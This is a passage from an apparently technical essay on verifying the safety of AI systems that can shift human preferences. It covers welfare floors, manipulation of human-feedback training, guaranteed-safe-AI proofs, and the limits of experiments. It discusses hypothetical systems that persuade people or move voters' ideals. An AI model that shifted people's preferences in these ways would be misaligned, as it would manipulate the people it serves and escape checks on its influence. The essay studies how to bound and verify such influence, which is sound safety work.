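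The paper also considers guaranteeing each person a minimum level of welfare. Among 2,387 people who had compared language models' answers, some were worse off than if the system had chosen at random, whether the researchers maximised total welfare, trained on pooled ratings or used the random dictatorship. Requiring θₙ · ψ ≥ 0 for every person removes these losses but lowers average welfare.

All of this assumes fixed preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimate each person's weights from past choices, and they evaluate the system's impact using the same θₙ that the person reports. They don't list this assumption among their limitations, though they do list others, such as whether welfare is a weighted sum of features. They see their work as complementing that of Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues, who showed that raters can manipulate standard training on human feedback and built an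 approximately strategy-proof alternative. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe the problem there as raters distorting their comparisons, which also presupposes that the raters have true preferences to misrepresent.

The welfare floor could cover influence if it required θ · ψ ≥ 0 for every set of weights each person could come to have, as well as for their present weights. This requirement would be unambiguous desirability with random choice as the baseline. What it allows would also shrink in the same way, feature by feature, starting with the features on which people's views are weak enough for the system to reverse.

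### What a safety proof would have to state

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed *guaranteed safe AI*, a scheme for AI systems with proofs of safety. Its *world model* describes how the system's actions affect the world, its *specification* sets out which effects are acceptable, and its *verifier* checks a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model.

For a system that can influence preferences, such a proof might establish that

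V(π, T, θ₀; θ*) ≥ V(π₀, T, θ₀; θ*) − ε

for every starting preference θ₀ in a set Θ₀, every law of motion T in a set L, and every judging preference θ* in a set J. V is how good the results of a policy are on average, according to θ*, and ε is the largest loss the specification tolerates.

The guarantee's meaning depends mostly on its sets and its baseline. Θ₀ specifies whose preferences the proof covers. L specifies what influence is possible, including the most that any one person could change. J specifies whether to judge by the initial preferences, the final ones or, as in unambiguous desirability, every reachable one. The baseline π₀ must be specified as no auction, an auction without a campaign or a rival's assistant. Honest reporting needs a second inequality, with the same sets, that compares an honest report with every misreport. This comparison must include whatever the system does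 to people's preferences after hearing the report, because an auctioneer who persuades B after reading A's bid gives A a reason to lie.

A verifier can check such inequalities, but it can't check whether L contains the ways real people change or whether J contains the right judges. For the budget vote, the mathematics is easy, but it is hard to establish that the system moves nobody's ideal by more than 5. If that holds and voters have single-peaked preferences, the median moves by at most 5. If people also lose 1 for each unit between the budget and their ideal, nobody loses more than 5 from that shift, judged by their initial preferences.

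Experiments can't establish that an AI system moves nobody's ideal by more than 5. If a trial with 2,000 people finds no larger move, the true share of people who move further could still be as high as about 3 in 2,000, at 95% confidence. In a town of 100,000 voters, that would be 150 people, and the proof would need to allow their ideals to move without limit. The effect on the median would still be limited, because those 150 people can shift it by at most 150 places along the ordered list of ideals, in addition to the shift of up to 5 from everyone else.

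Even that trial assumes that the researchers know how far each ideal moved from where it would have been without the system, but nobody can observe the same person both with and without it. Keeping a randomly chosen group away from the system gives a baseline for the group as a whole, but not for any individual, and only while the group remains unaffected. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, imagine hospitals where junior radiologists train on images that an AI system has already marked and senior ones lose the skill of reading scans unaided. Once every hospital works this way, there is no unaffected group left for comparison.

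Trivedi and colleagues argue more generally that people, institutions and other AI systems adapt once a system is deployed, so how the world changes depends on the system's policy. A law of motion estimated before deployment may therefore fail afterwards, as in the Lucas critique. A proof could allow for this by making L larger, to cover more of the ways people might respond. But a larger L usually makes more preferences reachable, and if a policy must be acceptable under all of them, fewer policies will pass.
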